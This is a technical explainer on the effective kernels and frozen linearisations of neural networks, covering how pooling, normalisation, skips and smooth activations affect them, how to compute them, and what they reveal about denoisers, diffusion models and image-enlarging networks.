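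An exact description can still contain little information about the image. Suppose the activation in the two-layer example, again without biases, is a ReLU capped at 1.5. The first layer's values 2, −1 and 2 become 1.5, 0 and 1.5, and all three slopes are zero. Both effective kernels are therefore zero, and the outputs, 1.5 and 3, come entirely from the effective biases. The zero kernels are correct because small changes to the pixels do not change the output, but they no longer show which pixels raised the values above the cap.

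### Pooling

Max pooling copies one value from each window and discards the others. For a given image, one can write it as a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the largest values. Monke and colleagues give an example with two 2-by-2 windows:

```
 1   2  |  1   4
-1  -4  |  2   3
```

The largest values are 2 and 4. If one writes the grid in a single list, row after row, these are the second and fourth entries, so the matrix is

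```
0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
```

A max-pooled value has the effective kernel and effective bias of the value it copies. If the largest value moves to another position in the window, the kernel switches to the one for that position. The boundaries between affine regions therefore include the images for which two values tie for the largest in a window. Monke and colleagues order the values in a 2-by-2 window by comparing every pair, which takes six comparisons. The slope pattern alone no longer determines the affine function, so one must also record which position holds the largest value.

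Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights, applied to each channel separately, so it needs no such record. It averages the effective kernels in its window. In the two-layer example without biases, the outputs 2 and 4 have the kernels (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −2) when written over the whole image. Max pooling over these outputs gives 4 and keeps the second kernel, while average pooling gives 3, with the kernel (0.5, −0.5, 1, −1).

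### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. Each output value then depends on the other images in the batch, so no kernel over a single image can reproduce it. After training, the network uses a fixed, stored mean and standard deviation, which makes the layer affine.

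If batch normalisation directly follows a convolution without a bias, one can merge the two into one convolution. Wan and Choe give the new kernel and bias as

w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε) and b′ = β − γμ / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose γ = 2, β = 1, μ = 1 and the square root is 4. The kernel [1, −1] becomes [0.5, −0.5], with a bias of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Wan and Choe rebuilt their trained networks in this way and confirmed that the accuracy stayed the same.

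Even a convolution without a bias can therefore gain one from the batch normalisation that follows it. To build bias-free networks, Mohan and colleagues had to remove the additive parts of batch normalisation as well.

### Skip connections

A skip connection carries a feature map past one or more layers. A residual network such as ResNet-50 adds this map to the output of those layers, so the effective kernels and effective biases of the map and the output also add. If the two-layer network also added the first pixel of each receptive field to its output, the first output would be 2 + 3 = 5. Its effective kernel would be [1, −1, 0] + [1, 0, 0] = [2, −1, 0], which gives 2·3 − 1 = 5.

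Some networks instead stack the two feature maps as separate channels, and each channel keeps its own effective kernels. Neither adding nor stacking the maps requires holding anything new fixed. The sign of the sum determines the slope of a ReLU applied after the addition.

Skip connections change the form of the formula, which Navarrete Michelini and colleagues state for networks whose layers form a single chain. If a block adds its input to its output, its matrix M becomes I + M, where the identity matrix I represents the skip. Multiplying out several such blocks gives a sum over all routes through the network, including those that bypass some blocks.

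### Stride and padding

A convolution with a stride above 1 is still linear, because the stride only removes rows from the convolution's matrix. Transposed convolutions, which many networks use to enlarge their feature maps, are also linear. Both can be folded in exactly without holding any input-dependent behavior fixed.

Zero padding can also be folded in exactly, but it changes the effective kernels near the border. In the two-layer example with the first-layer bias of 0.5, adding a zero at each end of the hidden feature map after the ReLU gives 0, 2.5, 0, 2.5 and 0. At the last position, K₁ = [1, 2] covers 2.5 and the padding zero, so the output is 2.5. The effective kernel there is [1, −1] on the last two pixels, 2 and 0, and the effective bias is 0.5.

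If the image continued with a black pixel, the first layer would compute one more value from two black pixels, 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the output would instead be 2.5 + 2·0.5 = 3.5. The effective kernel would be [1, 1, −2] and the effective bias 1.5. Padding a hidden layer therefore differs from surrounding the image with black, because the padding has no bias and doesn't depend on any pixel. An effective kernel near the border is still exact for its own position if one computes it with the padding the network uses.

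### Smooth gates and normalisation

Many newer networks use activations that are not piecewise linear. SiLU, also called Swish, is z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and has a similar shape. Both multiply z by a gate that varies continuously with z.

For a given image, one can still compute every gate and treat it as a constant. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues call this freezing and distinguish it from linearisation, the usual approximation by a tangent. The derivative of SiLU is

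σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)),

whereas the frozen factor is only σ(z). The extra term in the derivative arises because a change in z also changes the gate.

| z | SiLU output | Frozen factor | Frozen factor × z | Derivative | Derivative × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.238 | −0.091 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.762 | 1.091 | 2.182 |

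In each row, the frozen factor times z gives the output, but the derivative times z does not. At z = −2, the frozen factor is positive and the derivative is negative. Adding the tangent's intercept, −z²·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), to the derivative times z gives the output. At z = 1, the intercept is −0.197, and 0.928 − 0.197 = 0.731. With ReLU, freezing and linearisation give the same result because a small change in z does not change the gate.

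We can freeze attention in the same way. An attention layer computes a vector, called a value, at each position, and outputs weighted averages of the values. The weights depend on the input through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If we hold the weights fixed, the output is linear in the values, which are a linear function of the layer's input.

Instance normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature map, and layer normalisation computes them over a different set of values, such as all channels at one position. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues hold both statistics fixed, which makes the layer affine. Fixing only the standard deviation also makes it affine, since the mean is already a linear function of the values.

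When layer normalisation acts on two values, 4 and 2, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. With both statistics fixed, the first output has the weights [1, 0] and the constant −3. With only the standard deviation fixed, it has the weights [0.5, −0.5] and no constant. Both descriptions give the correct output of 1. However, the derivatives of that output with respect to the two values are zero, because layer normalisation turns the larger of any two different values into 1 and the smaller into −1, so a small change to either value doesn't change the outputs.

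Many affine functions agree with a network at a single point, including one with all its weights set to zero and the whole output in the constant. In a piecewise-linear network, the affine function must match the network throughout a region, and only one function does. With smooth factors, the choice of what to freeze is a convention that one has to state and defend.

Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that freezing is justified because it generalises the weights of a linear model. They call a vector sent backwards through the frozen network a pullback. For a single output, the pullback is the corresponding row of the frozen matrix. The gradient also includes how the factors themselves would change, which they consider separate from what the network currently does to the image. Finding how the output would respond to a small change in the image requires the gradient rather than the pullback.

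### Frozen factors in language models

The largest demonstration of freezing comes from language models. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes the normalisation scales, activation gates and attention weights in models from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The input is a sequence of vectors that represent pieces of text, and the output is the vector from which the model predicts the next piece. Many such models have no biases in their linear layers, so the frozen network has no constant term.

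The frozen matrices reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden computed this error as the standard deviation of the differences divided by the standard deviation of the output. The error was about one in a thousand with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which suggests the error comes from rounding. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

The small error confirms that the method works as intended, but it is little evidence about the models, since correctly frozen factors must reproduce the output. Golden could also have frozen different factors in some cases. Several of the models use SwiGLU, which multiplies a Swish of one linear function of the input by a second linear function. Golden freezes the Swish and leaves the second function free. Freezing the second function and the sigmoid inside the Swish instead, and leaving the first function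 free, would give the same output but generally a different matrix.

Despite the word "locally" in the paper's title, Golden says that the frozen matrices are nearly exact only at the input used to compute them, and that the matrices for an input a short distance away would be extremely different.

Monke and colleagues mention that smooth activations can also be approximated with straight pieces. This restores the affine regions, but the result only approximates the original network, and a close fit may require many pieces. They consider the resulting number of branches impractical for their decision trees.

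### The scaling property

As the previous section showed, brightening or dimming the image leaves the slopes of a bias-free ReLU network unchanged, so its output scales with the image:

f(αx) = αf(x) for every α ≥ 0.

The proof by Mohan and colleagues also covers both kinds of skip connection. Leaky ReLU and average pooling preserve the property too, as does max pooling, because the largest value in a window remains the largest when the inputs are scaled. For α = 0, the equation means that a black image gives an output of zero. The equation does not hold for negative α, which would reverse the signs.

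A bias breaks the property. With the first-layer bias of 0.5, the image (3, 1, 2, 0) gives the outputs 2.5 and 5. Reducing the brightness to a quarter gives the image (0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0) and the first-layer values 1, 0.25 and 1. Every gate is now open, and the outputs are 1.5 and 2.25 instead of a quarter of the original values, 0.625 and 1.25. The bias stays the same while the pixel values shrink, so it has more influence on the gates.

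The scaling property helps image-denoising networks handle noise levels that they did not encounter in training. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, Markou (2026) builds such a network from ConvNeXt blocks, which are convolutional blocks that normally contain layer normalisation and GELU. Both would break the property. GELU's gate changes with the size of its input, and layer normalisation divides by a statistic that grows with the input, so its output stays the same when the input doubles. Markou replaced GELU with leaky ReLU, and layer normalisation with a batch normalisation that only divides by a stored standard deviation. The property therefore holds only after training, once the standard deviation is fixed.

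Markou measured the scaling error as the size of f(αx) − αf(x) relative to the size of αf(x). For α = 1/4, 1/2, 2, 4 and 8, the error was exactly zero, because computers can multiply by powers of two without rounding. For α = 0.3, 1.3, 3.7 and 6.1, it stayed below 0.0001. A single layer normalisation raised it to about 0.9. For comparison, a network whose output did not depend on the image's scale would have an error of 0.84 at α = 6.1. Markou concludes that one should test each trained network for this scaling property instead of assuming it from the design.

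## How is an effective kernel computed in practice?

In the matrix form, each effective kernel is one row of a long product of matrices. This product can be written out for the small example network, but it is too large for a real one. A 224-by-224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The seventh of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers outputs 256 feature maps of 56 by 56 positions, or 802,816 values. The matrix from the image to this layer has about 121 billion entries and takes up 483 GB at four bytes per entry. Most entries are zero, because the receptive field at this layer is only 40 pixels wide. Each row still has up to 4,800 nonzero weights, so storing only those takes up to about 15 GB per image, and the matrix changes from image to image.

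Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose input and output each have 196,608 values, the size of a 256-by-256 colour image. They consider it infeasible to extract the full matrix, which would take up about 155 GB.

Most questions can be answered with only a few rows or columns of the matrix, and products with the matrix can be computed without forming it. Multiplying it by an image takes one forward pass with the network's slopes fixed, and multiplying its transpose by a set of output values takes one backward pass.

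### Rows

A row, which is one effective kernel, takes one backward pass:

1. Run the network on the image, with batch normalisation set to use its stored statistics.
2. Choose one value in a feature map, before its activation.
3. Put a 1 at that value and a 0 at every other value of the layer, and send these numbers backwards to the image.
4. Crop the result to the receptive field.

In a deep-learning library, step 3 is done by computing the gradient of the chosen value with respect to the image. For the second output in the two-layer example with the image (3, 1, 2, 0), the calculation starts with 1, the gradient of the output with respect to itself. Applying the kernel K₁ = [1, 2] backward gives (0, 1, 2), the gradient with respect to the first-layer values. Multiplying elementwise by the slopes (1, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 2), and applying K₀ = [1, −1] backward gives (0, 0, 2, −2), which is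 the second row of W₂D₁W₁.

A common mistake is to request the gradient of a whole feature map, which returns the sum of the kernels from all positions. One pass can still yield several separate kernels if the chosen values' receptive fields do not overlap. In the VGG-16 layer, neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart in the image, and the receptive fields of values 10 positions apart do not overlap. Computing all the layer's kernels then takes 100 × 256 = 25,600 backward passes instead of 802,816.

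### Columns and the effective bias

A column holds the weights with which one pixel reaches all the outputs. Signal processing calls this an impulse response. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and Zhu (2018), in *Multigrid Backprojection Super-Resolution and Deep Filter Visualization*, computed such columns for a network that enlarges images. Their procedure, Deep Filter Visualization, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and record the gain of every activation, which is its output divided by its input, or 1 if the input is 0.
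2. Replace each activation with a multiplication by its recorded gain.
3. Send an image of zeros through this frozen network. The outputs are the effective biases.
4. Send an image that is zero except for a 1 at one pixel, in one colour. Subtract the effective biases from the outputs to get the column.

In the two-layer example with a first-layer bias of 0.5, an image of zeros gives 0.5 at all three first-layer positions. Multiplying by the frozen slopes gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the second layer then outputs the effective biases, 0.5 and 1.0. An impulse at the second pixel gives −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in the first layer, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 after multiplying by the frozen slopes, and outputs of −0.5 and 1.0. Subtracting the effective biases from these outputs leaves −1 and 0, the second column of W₂D₁W₁.

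Freezing the gates changes the result. In the original network, the impulse would determine which gates are open, and the difference between its output and the output for a black image would be 1.5 and 1.0.

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues point out that the procedure can start at any layer and end at any later one, so it can also compute the effective weights between two hidden layers.

### Recording the slopes or copying them

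Deep Filter Visualization has to store a gain for every activation. In 2019, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues replaced this with a tool called LinearScope, which runs the image and a probe through the network side by side. At each ReLU, the tool derives the mask from the image and applies it to both. Max pooling and instance normalisation likewise apply the image's positions and statistics to the probe. The network then produces its normal output for the image and the frozen network's output for the probe. For a ReLU network, the change amounts to a few lines:

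```
def frozen_relu(batch):      # batch holds image, probe, zeros
    slope = (batch[0:1] > 0).float()
    return slope * batch
```

A probe of zeros gives the effective biases, and an impulse gives a column of the frozen matrix. The gradient of one of the probe's output values with respect to the probe gives a row. This gradient treats the masks as constants because they depend only on the image. The method therefore also works in networks with smooth gates, where the ordinary gradient would include the derivatives of the gates.

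Navarrete Michelini and colleagues justify the new design by the storage it saves. They report that recording all ReLU activations would take 58 GB for VGG-19, 90 GB for CycleGAN (which translates images from one style to another), and 4,147 GB for EDSR (which enlarges images). These figures appear to be a thousand times too large. VGG-19 has about 14.9 million ReLU values for a 224-by-224 image, which take up 59 MB at four bytes each. Storing only the gates would take one bit each, or less than 2 MB in total.

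The estimated speed-up of 2 to 10,000 times over Deep Filter Visualization assumes that the recordings do not fit in a graphics card's memory, so it is also doubtful. LinearScope is still simpler, and it has worked on large networks. *Multi-Grid Back-Projection Networks* (2021) reports impulse responses from a network that enlarges images and has more than 20 million parameters.

Balestriero and Baraniuk use the same trick with three inputs, as in the code above: the image x, a probe u and an image of zeros. If fₓ is the network frozen at x, then fₓ(u) − fₓ(0) is the matrix times u. The formula in their theorem, f(x) − fₓ(u − x), has a sign error. For f(x) = x, it gives 2x − u instead of u.

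On a graphics card, processing the three inputs took at most about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary forward pass. Across 13 architectures, the method was on average about twice as fast as the fastest alternative based on automatic differentiation, with speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 7 times. It also runs on software that cannot compute gradients, but there it gives only columns and other forward products.

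### The strongest patterns

Individual rows and columns do not show what the frozen network does to an image overall. For that, one can use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix F into pairs of patterns. Each pair consists of an input pattern v and an output pattern u, both of length 1, with Fv = σu and Fᵀu = σv. The singular value σ is the factor by which the frozen network amplifies v. Power iteration finds the pair with the largest σ from forward and backward passes alone:

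1. Start with an image v of random numbers.
2. Send v through the frozen network and subtract the effective biases, which gives Fv.
3. Send the result backwards, which gives FᵀFv.
4. Rescale this image to length 1 and use it as the new v.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until v stops changing. The length of Fv is then σ.

This works because v is a mixture of all the input patterns, and each round multiplies each pattern's share by that pattern's σ², so the pattern with the largest σ soon dominates. In the two-layer example, F has the rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −2). Starting from (1, 0, 1, 0), the first round gives (1, −1, 4, −4) and the second gives a multiple of (1, −1, 16, −16). The image approaches a multiple of (0, 0, 1, −1), whose singular value is √8, or about 2.83.

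To find the next pair, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues subtract the first pair's contribution, σuvᵀ, from F and repeat the process. They also add a momentum term that speeds up convergence. Balestriero and Baraniuk instead iterate on several vectors at once and keep them perpendicular. Their version for square matrices needs only forward passes, but it finds eigenvectors (vectors that the matrix turns into multiples of themselves), which generally differ from singular vectors. For a U-Net, a common image-to-image architecture, ten iterations for the top 50 eigenvectors of ten images took 16 seconds.

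These methods are unnecessary for small images. Mohan and colleagues analysed patches of 40 by 40 grey pixels, for which the Jacobian is only 1,600 by 1,600, so they could decompose it completely.

### Every kernel of a small network

The AdjointBackMapV2 method of Wan and Choe computes all the effective kernels of a layer at once, including the weights of the biases that it treats as extra inputs. It first computes the Jacobian of the layer's input feature maps with respect to every pixel and bias. For each pixel, this Jacobian contains a stack of feature maps that show where the pixel affects the layer's input. The method then applies the layer's own convolution to these stacks, with the usual stride and padding, treating them as a batch of images. The result contains, for every output value, one weight for each pixel and one for each bias.

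One can keep the contributions of different input channels and positions separate or add them up. This gives four modes for convolutional layers, and a fifth mode is for the final fully connected layer. The last column gives the number of kernels for the third convolutional layer of VGG7, a small classifier, or for its final layer.

| Mode | Separate kernels for | What one kernel reproduces | Kernels |
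|---|---|---|---|
| RM4 | Channels and positions | One input channel's share of one value | 524,288 |
| RM3 | Channels | That channel's share, summed over all positions | 2,048 |
| RM2 | Positions | One feature-map value | 16,384 |
| RM1 | Neither | The sum of one feature map | 64 |
| RM0 | Classes | One class score | 10 |

RM2 gives the effective kernels as defined here. Each has 3,456 weights in VGG7, for 3,072 pixel values and 384 biases.

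The nearly exact reconstructions in the previous section came from RM2. Wan and Choe used it on VGG7 and two versions of ResNet20, one with batch normalisation and leaky ReLU and the other with ordinary biases and ReLU. All three networks classify 32-by-32 photographs from CIFAR-10 with about 90% accuracy. The test covered every layer except the first, whose kernels already act on pixels. VGG7's second layer alone provided 328 million values for comparison.

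They argue that a test of RM2 also verifies the other modes for convolutional layers. This is true of RM1, which adds up RM2's kernels, but not necessarily of RM3 and RM4, because errors in the separate channels could cancel in the sum.

Computing everything is slow even at this size. On CPUs, the tests took roughly 25 hours for VGG7, and 778 and 625 hours for the two versions of ResNet20. The slowest network took almost five minutes per image.

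### The reconstruction check

Anyone who computes an effective kernel should check that

kernel · input + effective bias = recorded value before the activation.

The effective bias must be computed separately, for example as the frozen network's response to an image of zeros. Subtracting kernel · input from the recorded value to get the bias would make the equation hold for any kernel, even a wrong one. Idiap's *fullgrad-saliency*, a package for attribution maps, automates this kind of test. When a user sets it up for a network, it checks whether the contributions of the input and the biases add up to the output.

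If the check fails, it helps to repeat it layer by layer, since the first layer that fails usually contains the cause.

| Observation | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| Errors appear in the first layer | One multiplied the kernel by raw pixels, but the network receives normalised ones |
| All values in a channel are off by the same amount | A bias is missing, often one from batch normalisation |
| The result depends on the other images in the batch, or changes from run to run | The network is still in training mode |
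| Only negative values disagree, and their recorded values are 0 | The ReLU overwrote the recorded values in memory |
| Errors begin at a smooth activation or an instance normalisation | One used the ordinary gradient instead of the frozen network |
| Tiny errors shrink with 64-bit numbers | Rounding |

To allow for rounding in values near zero, a small absolute tolerance is better than a purely relative one.

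More than one kernel can pass the check if a value entering an activation is exactly zero. For the image (2, 2, 1, 0) in the bias-free example, the first value in the first layer is 0. Deep Filter Visualization assigns it a gain of 1, which gives the kernel [1, 1, −2] at the first position. PyTorch's gradient uses a slope of 0, which gives [0, 2, −2]. Both kernels produce the correct output of 2 because the image lies on the boundary between two affine regions.

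A kernel can reproduce the network's output for one image without being a row of the Jacobian. For example, ReLU6 turns an input of 8 into 6, which a gain of 0.75 with no intercept reproduces as well as a slope of 0 with an intercept of 6. A second test distinguishes them by changing the image slightly and comparing the network's new output with the prediction from the old kernel and effective bias. If the input to the ReLU6 rises to 8.4, the gain predicts 6.3, while the slope and intercept correctly predict 6. In a piecewise-linear network, the prediction from a Jacobian row and its effective bias should be exact up to rounding if the change is small enough to keep every slope and pooling choice the same.

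## What do effective kernels show in networks that output images?

When a network outputs an image, one can compare each output pixel's effective kernel with the input around that pixel. Researchers have found these kernels much easier to interpret than those of image classifiers, and the clearest examples come from denoising.

### Denoisers as adaptive averages

Mohan and colleagues trained four bias-free convolutional architectures to remove random noise from photographs: a plain 20-layer chain called DnCNN, a recurrent network that applies the same five layers repeatedly, a U-Net, and a network with many skip connections. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

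The displayed kernels look similar in all four architectures. Each kernel's weights sum to one, so it computes a weighted average, although some weights are negative. The average covers the surrounding pixels in smooth areas, but near an edge it covers mainly the pixels on the same side. As the noise grows, the kernels widen but remain mainly on one side of an edge, so pixels in different surroundings have very different kernels.

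The classical method for comparison is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that applies the same linear function to every image. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean pixels and their mean is zero, the filter multiplies the noisy image by

Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹.

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) derives the same matrix as the Jacobian of the optimal denoiser for Gaussian data. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With a noise variance of 0.2, the filter for the first pixel has a weight of 0.7 on that pixel and 0.2 on its neighbour. With a noise variance of 1.8, the weights are 0.3 and 0.2. The neighbour's share of the total weight rises from 22% to 40%, so this filter also widens with noise.

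*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) notes that if the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the matrix is a convolution with a single kernel. The same kernel is applied to a blank wall and to the wall's edge, so it blurs the edge. A ReLU network can avoid the blur because its kernels vary with position.

Nothing in a bias-free network forces the weights to sum to one. The scaling property concerns multiplying an image by a number, whereas the sum of a kernel's weights determines what happens when every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, analyse a simple case that shows why training would lead there. Suppose N pixels share one unknown brightness, which varies between images with standard deviation τ. If noise is simply added to the pixels, the best denoiser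 gives each of them the weight τ²/(σ² + Nτ²), and the weights sum to

g = Nτ² / (σ² + Nτ²).

For τ = σ, the sum g is 0.5 with one pixel and 0.96 with 25 pixels. The remaining share of the estimate, 1 − g, comes from a constant, the average brightness of such regions. This constant contributes little when the denoiser has enough similar pixels to average.

### The patterns that a denoiser keeps

Mohan and colleagues also computed the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian for ten patches of 40 by 40 pixels with σ = 50. Most singular values were close to zero. For the others, the input and output patterns were nearly the same, so the network roughly projects the image onto a small set of patterns. These patterns resemble features of the clean image, while the discarded ones look like unstructured noise.

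The sum of the squared singular values, d, is an effective dimension, and the noise left in the output has a total variance of σ²d. The patches have 1,600 dimensions, but d was far smaller and fell roughly as 1/σ, so the remaining squared error grows roughly in proportion to σ. Doubling the noise level therefore about doubles the squared error, rather than quadrupling it as it would with a projection onto a fixed set of patterns.

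The sets for different noise levels are also nested. More than 95% of what the network keeps at a high noise level lies within what it keeps at a low one. As noise increases, the network therefore keeps fewer patterns, mostly without adding new ones, and those it keeps capture almost all of the clean image.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, looked more closely at these patterns. They treat the Jacobian as symmetric, which lets them write a bias-free denoiser as

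f(y) = Σ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

Each eigenvector eₖ is an image. The inner product ⟨y, eₖ⟩ measures how much of that image the noisy image y contains, and the eigenvalue λₖ determines how much of it the network keeps. In a U-Net trained on 100,000 small face images, the eigenvectors are waves that run along the contours of the face and fill its smooth areas. Their frequency rises as the eigenvalue falls.

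Such waves could reflect the structure of photographs or a preference of the networks, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained further networks on artificial images:

- The first set had smooth regions with smooth boundaries, for which similar patterns are known to be nearly optimal. As the noise decreased, the network's error fell at close to the best possible rate.
- The second set showed disks that differed only in position, size, and the brightness of disk and background. These are five degrees of freedom, so at low noise an optimal denoiser keeps five patterns. The network kept these five, but also waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which let through unnecessary noise.
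- The third set consisted of faces whose pixels had all been rearranged in the same way. The network denoised them much worse than normal faces.

The disks are the best evidence for a preference of the networks, since the waves there are of no use.

The eigenvector description depends on the Jacobian being symmetric, and not every denoiser's is. Markou measured the size of J − Jᵀ relative to that of J in the bias-free ConvNeXt network and found a value of 0.93, where 0 means symmetric and 2 is the maximum. This does not directly contradict Mohan and colleagues, who used other architectures and compared only the patterns with sizeable singular values. But the formula above does not hold for a Jacobian as asymmetric as Markou's, so singular vectors are the safer choice there.

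### The same kernels in a transformer

Transformers contain attention and layer normalisation, for which the ordinary Jacobian generally fails to reproduce the output. Saied and Fleuret avoid this problem in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*. They subtract the mean of all pixel values from the image, divide by the standard deviation, run any network on the result, and then reverse both steps. The whole function then satisfies

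f(ay + b) = a·f(y) + b

for every positive a and every b, where b is added to each pixel. Taking the derivative with respect to a, at a = 1 and b = 0, gives Jy = f(y). Taking it with respect to b shows that every row of J sums to one. The gradient of an output pixel is therefore an exact set of weights for it, whatever the network inside contains. The frozen matrix would reproduce the output too, but its rows generally differ from these gradients.

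Saied and Fleuret trained SwinIR, a transformer, only at noise level σ = 25 and tested it at σ = 5. Without the wrapper, the kernels were diffuse and the output was too smooth, as expected if the network still averaged as widely as it had to during training. With the wrapper, the kernels followed the edges and the output was closer to the clean image. The kernel comparison covers only two output pixels, and only the wrapped network's kernels are guaranteed to reproduce their pixels. The evidence for better denoising is broader, since it comes from tests at many noise levels.

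### Why the kernels are local

Denoisers are also the core of diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps to generate an image. These denoisers usually have biases and smooth activations, so the gradient of an output pixel measures its sensitivity to each input pixel, but the sum of the input pixels weighted by that gradient need not equal the output pixel's value.

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) averaged the absolute gradients over 1,000 noisy images per noise level. Its main network generates 32-by-32-pixel photographs. At a very low noise level, a 3-by-3 patch around the output pixel contained half of the total sensitivity, while at a noise level a thousand times higher, the patch had to be 13 by 13 to contain half. The averages confirm that the kernels widen with noise, but they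 don't show the signs of the weights or whether the kernels adapt to a single image.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* attributes this locality to the narrow kernels of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They point out that the receptive field of a U-Net generally covers the whole image, and that transformers, which have no built-in restriction to nearby pixels, also generate novel images. Niedoba and colleagues indeed found local gradients in two transformers.

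Lukoianov and colleagues instead derive the pattern from the training images, using the Wiener filter. In varied photographs, a pixel correlates mostly with its neighbours, and the networks' sensitivities are local. In centred faces, distant pixels such as those in the two eyes also correlate, and the sensitivities extend across the face. They then made imperceptible edits to the training images to add chosen correlations, and the trained network's sensitivities took on the added pattern. This is stronger evidence that the pattern comes from the data than the resemblance to the Wiener filter, because the experiment changed the data directly.

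The architecture still matters. Rearranging the pixels of the faces preserves all their correlations, so a Wiener filter would be no less accurate, but the convolutional network did much worse. The data seem to determine which pixels are worth using, but how well the network can learn to use them seems to depend on its architecture. The Wiener filter is also one fixed matrix, so it cannot explain why kernels differ between images.

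*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that part in a much simpler denoiser, which is also a model of the primary visual cortex. Each unit represents a small striped patch, and learned connections link the units. The Jacobian splits into successive steps. A change in the pixels first reaches the units whose patches match it, except inactive units, where ReLU gates block it. It then spreads through the connections between active units, and the units' patches turn the result back into pixels. After training on natural images, the excitatory connections mostly joined units whose stripes lie along a common line. If an image contains a contour, a change to one piece of it therefore spreads along the rest.

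### Memorised regions

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce parts of their training images. Mahajan and colleagues found that this shows in the Jacobian's row sums. In their formula for g, a memorised region has τ close to zero because the model has already learned its brightness. The weights are then nearly zero, and the output comes from the constant.

They computed complete Jacobians for two models at an intermediate noise level. One was Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the image. The other was a transformer they trained on faces, after watermarking 10% of the images and duplicating 20 images a hundred times each. The table lists the median row sums.

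| Region | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Face model |
|---|---|---|
| Images without memorised content | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Outside a memorised region | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Inside a memorised region | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Copies of whole training images | 0.54–0.58 | 0.45 |

A single weight is less informative than a row sum. An output pixel's weight on its own input pixel is small in a memorised region, but also in a smooth area, where the denoiser spreads the weight over many pixels. When Mahajan and colleagues used each quantity to mark the memorised regions in Stable Diffusion's images, the overlap with the true regions was 0.97 for the row sums and 0.77 for the single weights, where 1 is perfect. A low row sum shows that the output hardly depends on the brightness of the input, but row sums can also be low in regions that aren't memorised. Plain studio backgrounds in ordinary images have low sums because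 the model predicts them confidently.

### Enlarging and translating images

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues used LinearScope to study networks that enlarge images. For a classical method with one fixed kernel, the singular vectors are waves that cover the whole image. But for EDSR, a network that enlarges images fourfold, the input singular vectors are fine stripes, and the matching output vectors are recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye, a nose or a corner. The strongest output patterns are smooth and confined to a small area, while the weaker ones spread out and oscillate faster. The researchers compare these localised, oriented patterns to wavelets and to the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.

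They also compared EDSR with a simple four-layer network on a picture of a zebra. EDSR's patterns showed visible parts of the animal, while the small network's patterns had no clear local features. They concluded that better networks capture higher-level features, but they based this on looking at a few patterns.

In the image-translation network CycleGAN, most kernels are concentrated around the output pixel, but some also have large weights far away. When the network turned a photograph into a Japanese-style painting, output pixels all over the image drew on the same area in the upper part of the photograph. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues call this a copy-move strategy, in which the network takes a texture from one place and combines it with local pixels everywhere else.

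The analysis of a network for building facades used columns instead, which show where a single input pixel has an effect. Single pixels at corners or edges contributed to a whole window box in the output, as if they triggered a template.

They attribute the long-range weights to instance normalisation, which carries global information through its means and standard deviations. But their frozen network holds both statistics fixed, so these layers cannot link two distant positions, and the weights between those positions must have passed through the convolutions. The statistics may still contribute indirectly by determining the scales and which gates open. Replacing the texture in the source area and checking whether the whole painting changes would test copying more directly than the frozen weights do.

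### Changing receptive fields in auditory cortex

Neuroscientists use the same kernels to describe how the brain responds to sound. They traditionally describe an auditory neuron by its spectrotemporal receptive field, a fixed set of weights on the frequencies heard in the last fraction of a second. This linear model misses much of what neurons do. A convolutional network predicts their responses better, and its effective kernel at each moment is a spectrotemporal receptive field that changes with the sound.

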